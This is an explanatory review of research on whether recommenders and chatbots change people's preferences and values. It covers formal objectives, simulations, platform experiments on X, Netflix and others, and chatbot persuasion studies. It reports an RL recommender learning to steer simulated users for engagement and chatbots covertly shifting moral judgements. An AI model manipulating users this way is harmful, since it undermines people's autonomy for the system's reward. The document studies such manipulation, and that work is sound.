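Who gives the feedback also matters. A paid evaluator who is fooled by a confident wrong answer has a false belief, but her wants probably haven't changed. The user who later receives such answers took no part in the training. If the developer instead trains on users' own ratings over many conversations, the chatbot influences the same people who supply its reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans described the same loop for recommenders.

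### Requiring every self to agree

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD themselves. Its aim is to allow influence only when nobody could object to it, including any version of the person. A policy π is unambiguously desirable if

EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(inaction) for every θ in Θ

where EUθ is the total score that the person in state θ would expect to give. In words, every state that the person could reach must rate the policy at least as highly as having no AI system. Among the policies that pass, the designer then picks one that is Pareto efficient, which means that no other passing policy is better for one state without being worse for another.

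Doing nothing always passes the test, because it is as good as itself. The system therefore always has a permitted action, but often it has no other. In Bob's case, each conspiracy theory he is shown lowers the score by 110 points compared with inaction, judged by his original preferences, so a policy that shows him even one fails. By contrast, the test permits a language tutor to teach a beginner if both she and the fluent speaker she becomes prefer lessons to no lessons, even if the lessons change what she enjoys reading.

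The word "every" makes the test strict, because Θ includes any state that the person could reach under some policy, including states that only manipulation would produce. If the tutor could turn its student into someone who hates foreign languages, that hypothetical student could also veto the lessons. More capable systems can bring about more states, so they would tend to face more vetoes and have fewer permitted actions. Carroll and colleagues think that if a system has no unambiguously good action, its designers should ask whether to build it at all.

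Inaction is also hard to define. A video app has to show something, and Carroll and colleagues admit that their choice of news as the default in the clickbait example is somewhat arbitrary. If they had chosen clickbait as the default, showing people clickbait would have counted as inaction.

### Same numbers, opposite verdicts

Carroll and colleagues doubt that a better formula would solve the problem. In their personal trainer example, Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. She doesn't want nudges when she is tired, but once she is energised she wants them, even for times when she is tired. The numbers are the same as Bob's, with −100 for the first nudge and +100 for each later one.

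Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. But an objective that uses only the structure of the DR-MDP must treat them alike, because the model does not distinguish them. If the right answers differ, every such objective gives the wrong answer for at least one of them. Carroll and colleagues accept that Diana's case is debatable, since she may have a right to be left alone.

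One objection is that the model omits relevant facts, such as that conspiracy theories are false and exercise is healthy, which would distinguish the two cases. Carroll and colleagues reply that it would be very hard to include everything relevant and to get people to express it as numbers. This is a practical difficulty, so it doesn't show that a richer model must fail. They also suggest one way to enrich the model. In a DR-MDP, people score situations and actions, but they can't directly score the change from one state to another. If they could, Diana might approve of becoming energised while Bob objected to becoming a conspiracy theorist, and the two cases would no longer have the same numbers. The model would then include the preference-change preferences from the 2022 call.

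Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic. People usually do an acceptable job of helping friends and children whose preferences are changing, even without a theory of what is optimal. An AI system might do the same, though its designer would still have to decide which kinds of influence are acceptable.

### Penalising shifts in a simulation

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tested a compromise in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, two years before some of them compared the eight objectives. They trained recommenders on a sum of three scores, so that no single version of the user determined the whole score. All the users were simulated, because researchers can't directly observe a real person's true preferences to check the results.

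In the simulation, a user's preferences are represented as a direction on a circle, and an item earns more engagement the more closely it matches that direction. At each step, the recommender offers a selection and the user picks an item, usually one that suits her. Her preferences then shift towards tastes she expects the feed to satisfy, following a rule adapted from Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. All users start near 130 degrees. By design, users choose more predictably when their preferences are around 80 or 270 degrees, which creates an incentive for the recommender to move them there.

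All three scores evaluate the items the user actually picked. The first uses her current preferences, which corresponds to ordinary engagement. The second uses her initial preferences, and the third uses the preferences she would have developed with a feed of random items, which stands in for having no recommender. The experimenters trained both short-sighted recommenders and long-horizon ones, the latter by reinforcement learning (RL). For each type, they trained one recommender on current engagement alone and another on all three scores with equal weight. In the results below, they had full access to the users' true preferences for both training and scoring.

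| Scored by | Short-sighted, no penalty | RL, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalised | RL, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Baseline preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised RL recommender got the most engagement by gathering its users in one region of the circle, where they chose items that their original selves would have valued at about zero. The short-sighted recommender also pushed users towards that region, though less strongly. With the penalty, the RL recommender's sum rose from 6.33 to 16.05.

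That rise is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise the sum and the other one wasn't. The fall in engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 is more informative. It is a loss of about 30%, which a company that earns money from engagement would notice. Carroll and colleagues also say they chose a setting in which an RL recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate users, and that not every real setting will be like that.

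The penalty also depends on the baseline. A feed of random items is not the same as no feed, since people who put the app down might read a book or talk to friends. The penalised objective discourages any departure from the initial and baseline preferences, including changes the user would welcome. The experimenters describe this as deliberately conservative.

A real company wouldn't know its users' true preferences, so the experimenters also tried a version that had to estimate them. They trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, which recorded only what users saw and what they picked. As Armstrong and Mindermann's proof implies, the model also needed an assumption about how people choose, and the experimenters supplied one that matched how the simulated users chose. When they instead gave the model a somewhat wrong assumption, it still predicted preferences fairly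 well.

The experimenters then trained new recommenders on the estimated users. The unpenalised recommender had a sum of 3.36 when scored by true preferences, and the penalised one had 15.52. The sums were 7.17 and 15.15 when scored with the estimates, as a company would have to do. The estimates ranked the two correctly but gave the manipulative recommender more than twice its true score.

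## Have recommender systems been shown to change preferences?

Recommender systems have not yet been shown to change preferences in the strict sense. Experiments have shown that they change what people watch, share and follow, and one experiment on X found that the feed algorithm also changed some users' political opinions. But the large field experiments did not then give everyone the same options and information to see whether their choices still differed.

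The early evidence comes from the laboratory. In 2013, Gediminas Adomavicius and colleagues published three experiments on the predicted ratings that recommenders often display next to an item. In the first two, people saw a predicted rating for a television programme, watched the programme, and rated it straight afterwards. The experimenters had set some predictions too high or too low, and viewers' ratings moved towards the number they had seen. In the third experiment, the effect grew in proportion to the distortion.

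A viewer who gives four stars instead of three may have enjoyed the programme more, or she may only have taken the number on the screen as a hint about how to use the scale or how good the programme was. Viewers gave their ratings immediately after watching, so the ratings can't show whether they would pick a similar programme a week later. The ratings do show a problem with the data, since a recommender that learns from ratings it has influenced will seem more accurate than it is.

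### Changing the feed changes behaviour

Kalra later worked with an Indian video and image platform similar to TikTok, called TipTop in the resulting paper, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025). The platform's recommender uses each user's past behaviour to calculate a preference vector, a list of numbers that represents their tastes. From February 2023 until the end of the year, it gave about 2 million users random vectors instead, so their feeds no longer depended on what they liked. About 6 million others kept the normal feed. Kalra analysed 231,814 active Hindi-language users over the first month.

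The study focused on "toxic" posts, which it defined as posts scoring above 0.2 out of 1 on Google's software for detecting abusive language. Most of the toxic political posts were hostile to India's Muslim minority. Users with random feeds spent 35% less time on the app and saw 27% fewer toxic posts. They shared only 20% fewer, because they shared the toxic posts they did see at an 18% higher rate. Users who had seen the least toxic content beforehand saw more of it with random feeds, as their monthly number of toxic posts rose from about 10 to 13, but they didn't share more.

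Kalra concludes that users' existing tastes mostly determine what they share, and estimates the feed's influence with the formula

s = q^θ × p^(1−θ)

where s is the toxic proportion of what a user shares, q is the toxic proportion of what she sees, and p is her own taste for toxic posts. The influence of the feed, θ, comes out at 0.16. Suppose a user's taste is for 10% toxic posts and the app halves the proportion it shows her, from 10% to 5%. The toxic proportion of her shares then falls only to about 9%.

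This estimate is evidence about behaviour, but it can't show that tastes are stable, because Kalra's model holds p, a user's tastes, fixed. In the model, the feed influences users only by changing their beliefs about what people like them consider acceptable to share. Kalra also measures p from what users shared in December 2022, when the algorithm was already choosing their posts. If the app had given someone a taste for toxic posts that autumn, Kalra's measure of p would include it as if she had always had it.

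A survey of over 8,000 users gives more direct evidence about attitudes. After the random feeds ended, the two groups had indistinguishable political attitudes, and the survey was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 percentage points. This is fairly good evidence that many months of a different feed had little effect on these attitudes. But TipTop was a small part of what people saw. The average user in the sample had spent about 14 minutes a day on it before the experiment, while Indians spend well over two hours a day on social media. With random feeds, the users who had seen the most toxic content also reported spending more time on other platforms.

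*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports a Netflix experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. All of the researchers worked for Netflix. One group of subscribers kept the recommender as it was at the start, and the other received each update as Netflix released it. The updates increased total viewing and the share of plays that came from recommendations. They also moved viewing away from the biggest hits towards moderately popular titles, with little effect on the most obscure ones.

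Plays are behaviour, and Aridor and colleagues explain the change without any change in taste. In their model, a title's appeal to a viewer is

appeal = general popularity + personal fit + b

where b is a bonus that counts only if Netflix recommends the title, because she then doesn't have to search for it. She plays the title with the most appeal, or does something else if none scores above zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that popularity and fit add up to −2 for a hit thriller and −0.5 for a documentary, and that b is 1. If Netflix recommends the thriller, nothing scores above zero and she reads a book. If it recommends the documentary, that scores 0.5 and she watches it. Her viewing log changes but her tastes don't.

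The model assumes fixed tastes, as Kalra's does, so it shows that the results don't require a change in taste. Two months of documentaries may also have made some people like documentaries more, however. To find out, Netflix would need to ask people what they wanted or give both groups the same menu at the end. Researchers studying platforms have rarely asked users what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* reports that almost no earlier studies examined how well ranking algorithms satisfied users' stated preferences compared with a chronological or random feed.

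### Political opinions

Researchers who study political feeds usually ask people about their political views. In the best-known study, academics working with Meta during the 2020 US election replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but the researchers detected no effect on their political attitudes.

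That result doesn't rule out an effect of feed algorithms on political attitudes. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) points out that switching an algorithm off may not undo what it did earlier. The researchers tested the effects of switching X's algorithm on and off in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. Before the experiment, 76% of their participants used X's algorithmic feed and 24% used its chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, after which 4,965 people completed a final survey. This let them compare people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed.

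| Effect in standard deviations | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| View that investigating Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes to the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

(Affective polarisation is the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one. None of the effects of switching the algorithm off was statistically significant at the 5% level.)

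The shifts were small but noticeable. About 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The effects seem to have occurred mainly among Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

The policy question comes closest to measuring a preference, because participants ranked issues such as crime, immigration and inflation by priority. But someone who reads more posts about crime may rank it higher because she now believes there is more of it, not because she cares more about safety. Opinions about the Trump investigations and the war also mix beliefs about the facts with attitudes to the people involved. Gauthier and colleagues didn't try to separate them, so the results establish a change in opinion but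 not a change in what people want.

According to the University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA*, opinions about current issues may change faster than party identity, which might take much longer than a few weeks. Feelings about the parties can also change quickly if researchers choose the posts for that purpose. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used language models to re-rank people's X feeds as they loaded. Moving posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes up or down the feed affected how participants felt about the parties. This experiment shows that a feed can change attitudes, whereas Gauthier and colleagues tested the effects of X's own algorithm.

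### Did the effect on X last?

Gauthier and colleagues conclude that X's algorithm has lasting effects, but they didn't switch anyone back and survey them again. They infer persistence from a different group, people who started on the algorithm and left it, whose opinions didn't change after they left. One would expect this if the algorithm had earlier changed the group's opinions and the change had lasted.

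The two groups may differ in other ways, however. People get X's chronological feed only if they choose it, and those who had were slightly older, better educated and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who like to control their own feed might also react differently to an algorithm, and they had no measure of that preference. A direct test would be to return the people who switched to the algorithm in July to the chronological feed in September, then survey them again at Christmas.

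Even if people's opinions stay changed after an algorithm is turned off, the reason might be a lasting change in what they see instead of in their preferences. X's algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists, and they still follow those accounts when the algorithm is off. By the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher in their chronological feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Those extra posts could keep their opinions more conservative.

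Gauthier and colleagues think this also helps explain why experiments in which people left Facebook altogether have found political effects, such as a reduction in political polarisation in 2018. People who leave the platform stop seeing the accounts they follow, which they would still see if they only switched off the algorithm. To test whether preferences have changed, researchers would therefore have to reset what people follow, or give everyone the same fresh feed, before asking what they want to see.

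### The user or the algorithm?

A user's behaviour can also stay different for weeks even though their preferences haven't changed, because the recommender has learned something new about them. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, argue that this happened after a Chinese short-video platform tried to get users to go to bed.

Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For about a week in the spring of 2022, the platform slightly boosted these clips in its rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen 10% of its users. Each of these users could receive at most one boosted clip. In a sample of 200,000 users, half of them from the boosted group, about 18% of the boosted users received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others.

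During the campaign, the boosted group's late-night use was 14.75% higher than the control group's, and its total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the boost ended, its late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues' explanation is that the recommender had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would have liked. It had little evidence of this interest, because people can't respond to videos they never see. The reminders revealed the interest, and the recommender adjusted the feed. For the next eight weeks it gave the boosted group more videos from categories popular with celebrity fans. The share of recommendations devoted to games, for instance, was 3.9% higher than in the control group, while the shares for books and cars were lower.

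Luo and colleagues tested an alternative explanation, that the clips worked as advertisements and made people keener on celebrities. They looked at how often people watched a video once the app had recommended it. This rate rose in almost every category, and no more reliably in those close to celebrity content. Advertising should have concentrated the rise more in those categories. Use of live streams, which the short-video recommender doesn't control, didn't change.

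Still, nobody observed the recommender learning, and some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. The shift in recommendations would also happen if users' tastes had changed first, because a recommender shows more games to people who watch more games. In the following weeks, the share of celebrity videos rose only from about 2.03% of the feed to 2.04%, a relative increase of 0.58%. Luo and colleagues also predicted that the feed would change most for users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

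Habit could also explain some of the result, since the effect faded over the eight weeks. Luo and colleagues concede that they can't fully rule out that the clips strengthened people's general attachment to the platform.

Their experiment therefore doesn't prove that users stayed the same, but it shows how engagement could plausibly stay higher without any change in the user, so lasting engagement isn't proof of a new taste. The same problem may affect the phone experiment, in which people who were paid to use social media less kept using it less after the payments ended. Three weeks of lighter use gave the apps less data to learn from, which may have made their feeds less appealing afterwards.

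A platform could separate the two explanations by running the campaign for a random half of its users. Within each half, it would also randomly choose whose behaviour that week the recommender learns from and whose data it discards. If, to use invented numbers, the campaign raised late-night use two months later by 4% where the recommender kept the data and by 1% where it didn't, about 3 points would come from the algorithm's learning and 1 point from the users. The recommender would also have to ignore new behaviour until the final measurement, because otherwise it would start to learn about any users who really had changed. Netflix's experiment shows that a company can hold back updates from a group of users for two months, although this test would need a stricter freeze.

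The remaining 1 point could still come from habit or from people discovering something they already liked, so the platform would also need the comparison groups that distinguish such learning from a change in taste.

### What simulations can add

Experiments on real users are expensive and need a platform's cooperation, which is one reason researchers simulate users instead. In 2022, Franklin and colleagues called for simulations with valid assumptions about how preferences change, but these assumptions are still the simulations' main weakness.

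*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulates the feedback loop between users and recommenders. The simulation starts from the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. Each time a simulated user picks something, she takes a recommendation with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate. Otherwise she chooses from a list of items she is aware of. This list consists of the most popular items overall (40%), the items she has picked most often (40%), and random items she hasn't tried (20%). The recommender retrains on all users' choices at regular intervals.

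When she chooses for herself, each item on the list has a chance proportional to e^(V/τ), where τ sets how random her choices are and

V = c + G log(1 + s) + λ/(1 + s) + noise

Here, s is the item's popularity, G measures how unevenly she has spread her past choices, λ gives rare items a small advantage, and c is her average level of activity. Since c is the same for every item, it doesn't affect which one she picks. A liking for jazz over folk enters the model only through her past choices, which keep jazz on her list, since V has no term for it.

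When Barlacchi and colleagues held the adoption rate fixed in their simulation and followed users over time, each user's consumption became less varied. This happened with every recommender they tried and with both datasets. Users with higher adoption rates had often consumed a wider variety of things by the end, but this was mostly because their consumption was more varied to begin with. Comparing users only at the end of the simulation could therefore suggest that recommenders increase variety, and would miss the narrowing over time.

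The simulation can't show that recommenders narrow people's tastes. The model builds in some repetition, because a user's past choices help fill the list she later chooses from. Barlacchi and colleagues describe the user's scores as her intrinsic preferences, but the model recalculates them from her behaviour at each update, so they change whenever her behaviour does. The simulation is more useful as a warning about interpreting real data. A user's choices can narrow because fewer things come to mind, even if she doesn't like any of them more, so narrowing in a log of her choices isn't evidence that her tastes have changed.

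Other simulations include a rule for changing tastes. A simple one would be

liking tomorrow = liking today + k × times shown today

Suppose a simulation assumes that each video a user watches raises her liking for its topic by k points. If k is 0.01 and the app shows her ten woodworking videos a day, her liking for woodworking rises by 3 points in a month, whereas if k is zero, it doesn't change. The simulation can show what follows from a value of k, but not what k is for real people. Running it with a million users makes the result more precise, but the result still depends on the assumed value. The same limitation applies to the simulated readers whom a recommender learned to polarise.

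Such a simulation can still show how big k would have to be before a recommender gained anything by changing its users, and so how small an effect experimenters need to be able to detect. It can also produce predictions to check against real people, but matching real click logs isn't a sufficient check because fixed and changing tastes can produce the same clicks.

Some researchers use language models as simulated users. They give the model a profile, such as a list of films that someone enjoyed, and prompt it to respond to recommendations as that person would. The researchers don't have to choose a value for k, but the model has already learned from text in which people describe growing to love a song or getting sick of it. If the simulated user warms to jazz after twenty jazz recommendations, that may reflect how people write about their tastes more than how their tastes change. The instructions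 also matter, since telling the model to stay in character could keep the simulated user's tastes from changing.

Researchers can check these simulated users by putting them through an experiment that has already been run on people. For example, they could repeat the X experiment using a language model trained before the results came out. If the simulated users became more conservative when the algorithm was switched on and did not change when it was switched off, as the real users did, researchers would have some reason to trust them about political opinions. Tastes would need a separate check, which would first require an experiment measuring how a recommender changes the tastes of real people.

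## Have conversations with language models been shown to change preferences and values?

Conversations with language models have changed people's attitudes, their moral judgements and their answers to questionnaires about values. None of the main experiments has shown that what people want changed while their beliefs stayed the same. The closest result is that, after a month, people who had talked to a warm chatbot reported more interest in AI companionship than people who had talked to a cold one.

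### Opinions and donations

Language models can change people's beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, and Costello and others reported in 2026 that language models can also talk people into such theories.

Attitudes can shift even when the software only helps with writing. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side, which affected both the opinions in their posts and their answers to a survey straight afterwards. Rahman and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, in which most participants didn't notice the influence and warnings didn't reduce it. The assistant also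 changed attitudes more than the same suggestions did when shown as plain text. That fits Bem's idea that people infer their attitudes from their own actions, in this case from what they have just written.

The largest experiments tested open persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 6,923 people in four preregistered experiments. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They didn't know whether their partner was an AI or a human. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political. Compared with that group, AI raised agreement by about 14 points. Elite competitive debaters, who had three weeks' notice and paid time to prepare, raised it by about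 8.

The AI systems seem to have been more persuasive because they made more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. The number of claims predicted a persuader's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. This suggests that people mostly changed their beliefs about what a policy would do. Someone who comes to support a policy because she has heard, rightly or wrongly, that it saves lives may have wanted to save lives all along. But Hackenburg and colleagues measured only agreement with the policy, so they can't distinguish changes in beliefs from changes in values.

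In the fourth experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group's, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers. These were real donations, though at most £1 was at stake. The model was instructed to describe what donations achieve, so people may have given more because they learned that a pound achieves more than they had thought, rather than because they came to care more about children.

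### Moral judgements

Moral judgements seem closer to what a person values. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate eight scenarios, such as a teacher hitting a sleeping student's hand with a ruler, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9. After each rating, the participant talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scenario again. In half the rounds, the chatbot discussed the scenario and tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other half, it chatted about neutral topics such as cats and dogs.

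The chatbot argued for leniency if a person's first rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5. Among the 47 people who answered again two weeks later, the high ratings fell from 7.48 to 6.98 straight after the chat and to 6.81 at the follow-up. The low ratings, which only 26 people had given, rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect lasted and grew.

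As in Brehm's free-choice experiment, the ratings behind the two-week result could have shifted without anyone changing their mind. When people rate something a second time, very high ratings tend to fall and very low ones tend to rise, and the chatbot always pushed in the direction the ratings would have drifted anyway.

Teng and colleagues' main index doesn't remove this drift. In the persuasion rounds, a fall from a high rating and a rise from a low one both count as positive changes. In the neutral rounds, rises count as positive and falls as negative, so they partly cancel out. If nobody were persuaded, but in both kinds of round a 7 drifted to 6 and a 3 drifted to 4, the average change as a proportion of the first rating would be 0.24 in the persuasion rounds and 0.10 in the neutral ones. That gap of 0.14 is close to the 0.13 that Teng and colleagues found after two weeks.

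A supplementary analysis handles this better by comparing high ratings with high ratings and low with low. Over the five minutes, ratings changed in the persuasion rounds but not in the neutral ones, so the immediate effect looks real. Over the next two weeks, high ratings from the neutral rounds fell, while those from the persuasion rounds stayed about the same. Teng and colleagues take this as evidence that persuasion lasted, but it means the gap between the two sets of ratings shrank. They compared the third rating with the second rather than the first, so it is unclear how much of the effect remained.

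*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) reports an experiment with two chatbots, one that reasoned from duties and rules and one that reasoned from consequences. People's moral inclinations moved towards those of the chatbot they talked to, and the shifts were still present two weeks later, though the one towards duties had partly faded. The paper concludes that participants had internalised the arguments. If so, they hadn't just been agreeing out of politeness. But accepting an argument is usually a change of belief rather than of preference. Philosophers disagree about whether a moral judgement is a belief or something more like a desire, so they would also disagree about whether these people's preferences had changed.

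### A chatbot that takes no side

The chatbots in those experiments argued for a position. In a preregistered experiment published in September 2026, Rahman and colleagues tested whether people's values would also shift after talking to a chatbot instructed not to argue for anything.

In each of three rounds, their 200 American participants read a real request for advice from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and filled in a questionnaire about their own values. One request came from someone offered a better-paid job in another city, whose partner liked the city where they lived. Another came from an 18-year-old who wanted to become a personal trainer, although his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. The third came from a 23-year-old who was about to move out, leaving a struggling family and a younger sibling with a learning disability who depended on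 his care. All three requests set a person's own interests against other people's. Their order varied between participants.

Only the second round involved AI. Three groups of 50 discussed the request with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The models were instructed to help the reader think, without recommending an action or advocating any values. The remaining 50 people read a fixed text of about 350 words, shown in the same window under the same "AI assistant" label. The same models had written it by restating the considerations already in the request. All four groups therefore saw AI-written text, but only the chat groups could reply to it.

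The questionnaire describes people with various values and asks how much each one is like the participant, from 1 to 6. It has 57 of these portraits, which Rahman and colleagues split into three sets of 19, so nobody saw the same one twice. They first checked with another 100 people that the sets gave similar results. The portraits measure four groups of values: openness to change (OC), self-enhancement (SE), which includes achievement and power, conservation (CO), which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence (ST), which is concern for others. The main score was

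personal focus = (4 OC + 3 SE)/7 − (5 CO + 5 ST)/10

Each pair of letters stands for a participant's average rating for that group of values, minus her average across all 19 portraits. The numbers 4, 3, 5 and 5 are how many portraits each group has. A positive score means that she puts more weight on personal values than on social ones. The effect of a chat is then

(chat group's score afterwards − before) − (control group's score afterwards − before)

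Straight after the chat, the difference from the control group was 0.43 points for ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). All three groups had moved towards personal focus, mainly through higher self-enhancement ratings. After the third round, the differences were between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant.

The fading is less certain than it looks from those numbers. Roughly a third of the narrowing of the gap came from the control group, whose personal focus rose by 0.11 in the last round. With 50 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences between groups of about 0.37 points or more, so it could easily have missed a smaller lasting shift.

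The scores are also relative, and the four groups' scores must add up to roughly zero, so when one rises the others have to fall. Suppose a participant's average ratings are 4.2 for openness, 3.5 for self-enhancement, 4.0 for conservation and 4.8 for self-transcendence (concern for others). Her personal-focus score is 3.9 − 4.4 = −0.5. (Her overall average is subtracted from both halves, so it cancels out.) If she then rates self-enhancement 0.7 points higher and changes nothing else, her personal-focus score rises to −0.2. Her average over all 19 portraits rises by 0.11, so her relative score for self-transcendence falls by 0.11, even though she gave the same answers about it. Something similar happened in the experiment. Participants described themselves as more interested in success, and their relative scores for self-transcendence fell although their raw ratings of it hardly changed.

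Even that is a self-description, and a person can come to see herself as ambitious without wanting anything new. The session took about half an hour. Participants were advising strangers, had nothing of their own at stake, and did not have to act on the values they reported. The chat groups also spent nearly four minutes longer on the second round than the control group, so the extra time to think may explain part of the shift.

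It is also unclear why all three models had the same effect. Rahman and colleagues suggest a connection with earlier findings that commercial models express individualistic Western values. But they had no group that discussed the request with another person, so they cannot rule out that any conversation about someone's dilemma makes people think more about what that person stands to gain.

The experiment also bears on Ashton and Franklin's worry that AI systems make their users more alike. People borrowed words and ideas from their own conversations when they wrote their advice, but neither the advice nor the value rankings in each group became detectably more similar.

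### Wanting the chatbot

A system can also change how much people want it. Hannah Rose Kirk, who led the call for socioaffective alignment, had asked for studies of real relationships with AI over time, and she also led one. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 2,028 British adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers directly altered the model's internal activity to create five versions that differed in warmth, and randomly assigned one to each participant. The warm versions joked, expressed emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while the cold ones were formal.

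Kirk and colleagues measured liking and wanting separately, since people can want something they no longer enjoy. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Meanwhile, people became sadder when conversations ended, and this sadness grew slightly faster with the warm versions. At the end of the month, people who had used a warm version were about 6 points more interested in seeking AI companionship, after adjusting for their interest at the start. A separate group of 1,506 people had only one conversation, and for them the warm versions made no detectable difference a month later.

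This is better evidence that people's wants changed than the recommender experiments have produced, because Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned the systems and asked people about their wishes before and afterwards. Still, the 6-point difference is between warm and cold versions, so part of it may come from cold versions putting people off. Sadness rose mostly in the last week, when participants were about to lose access, and the rise may be due more to saying goodbye than to steadily growing attachment.

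The warm versions also raised people's belief that AI systems are actually conscious by about 5 points. People may want a chatbot's company more because they think it has feelings, or because they have learned from experience what talking to a warm one is like. To rule out these explanations, the researchers could have let everyone try all five versions at the end, given them the same information about AI consciousness, and then asked which version they wanted to keep.

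One measure tested whether participants would give up extra time to say goodbye to the model, and 44% did. Warm versions of the model didn't increase this share on average, because many participants also said goodbye to the coldest one.

Kirk and colleagues also looked for people whose liking fell while their sadness at parting grew. They put 23% of participants in this group, and estimate that the warm versions added about one such person for every 23 users. Across all participants, a month with a warm version had no detectable effect on emotional health, loneliness or social connection. Moderately warm versions had the strongest effects, and by the researchers' measure, typical models released in 2025 were already fairly close to that level of warmth.

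### Why people's impressions say little about who changed

In the experiment on values, participants rated the AI on seven scales, including likeability, intelligence and trustworthiness. Together, the ratings accounted for 7.5% of the variation in how far people's values shifted, which wasn't statistically significant. Random ratings on seven scales would account for nearly 5% in a sample of that size.

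One reason is that the ratings barely distinguished between people's experiences. People who gave a high rating on one scale usually gave high ratings on the others, so the seven scales mostly measured whether someone liked the AI. The control group liked its fixed text almost as much. Each person's shift was also the difference between scores on two short questionnaires, a noisy measure that makes weak relationships hard to detect. The sample was too small to rule out a modest relationship.

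The ratings probably also measured the wrong thing. A user can tell whether a reply was clear and polite, but it is much harder for her to notice that the reply had three sentences on the salary and one on the partner, because she has no other version of the conversation to compare it with.

Teng and colleagues found that people liked the persuasive and neutral chatbots about equally and found them equally convincing. They infer that participants didn't notice the persuasion, though they don't report asking participants whether they did. In the experiments on policy, the proportion of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had made things up.

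However, people's impressions can be informative when the persuasion is open. When Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI down, it became less persuasive, and people's ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by about 12 points each. People may notice that they have heard many reasons without noticing which were false or left out. Developers who train chatbots on users' ratings therefore can't count on those ratings to reveal a shift in values.

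### How long do the changes last?

| What changed | Study | Contact with AI | Last measured | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude to social media | Jakesch and colleagues | One writing task | Straight afterwards | Not followed up |
| Attitudes to policies | Hackenburg and colleagues | About 14 minutes per policy | 5 to 10 months later | 1.9 of 12.9 points |
| Donations | Hackenburg and colleagues | One chat of about 10 minutes | About 4.5 months later | Nothing detectable |
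| Moral judgements | Teng and colleagues | Four persuasive chats of 5 minutes | About two weeks later | Some shift, but its size is unclear |
| Moral inclinations | *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* | A chat with a rule-based or consequence-based model | Two weeks later | Both shifts, one of them smaller |
| Value priorities | Rahman and colleagues | One chat of up to 10 minutes | The next task | Nothing detectable |
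| Interest in AI companionship | Kirk and colleagues | Chats every weekday for four weeks | End of the four weeks | Not followed up |

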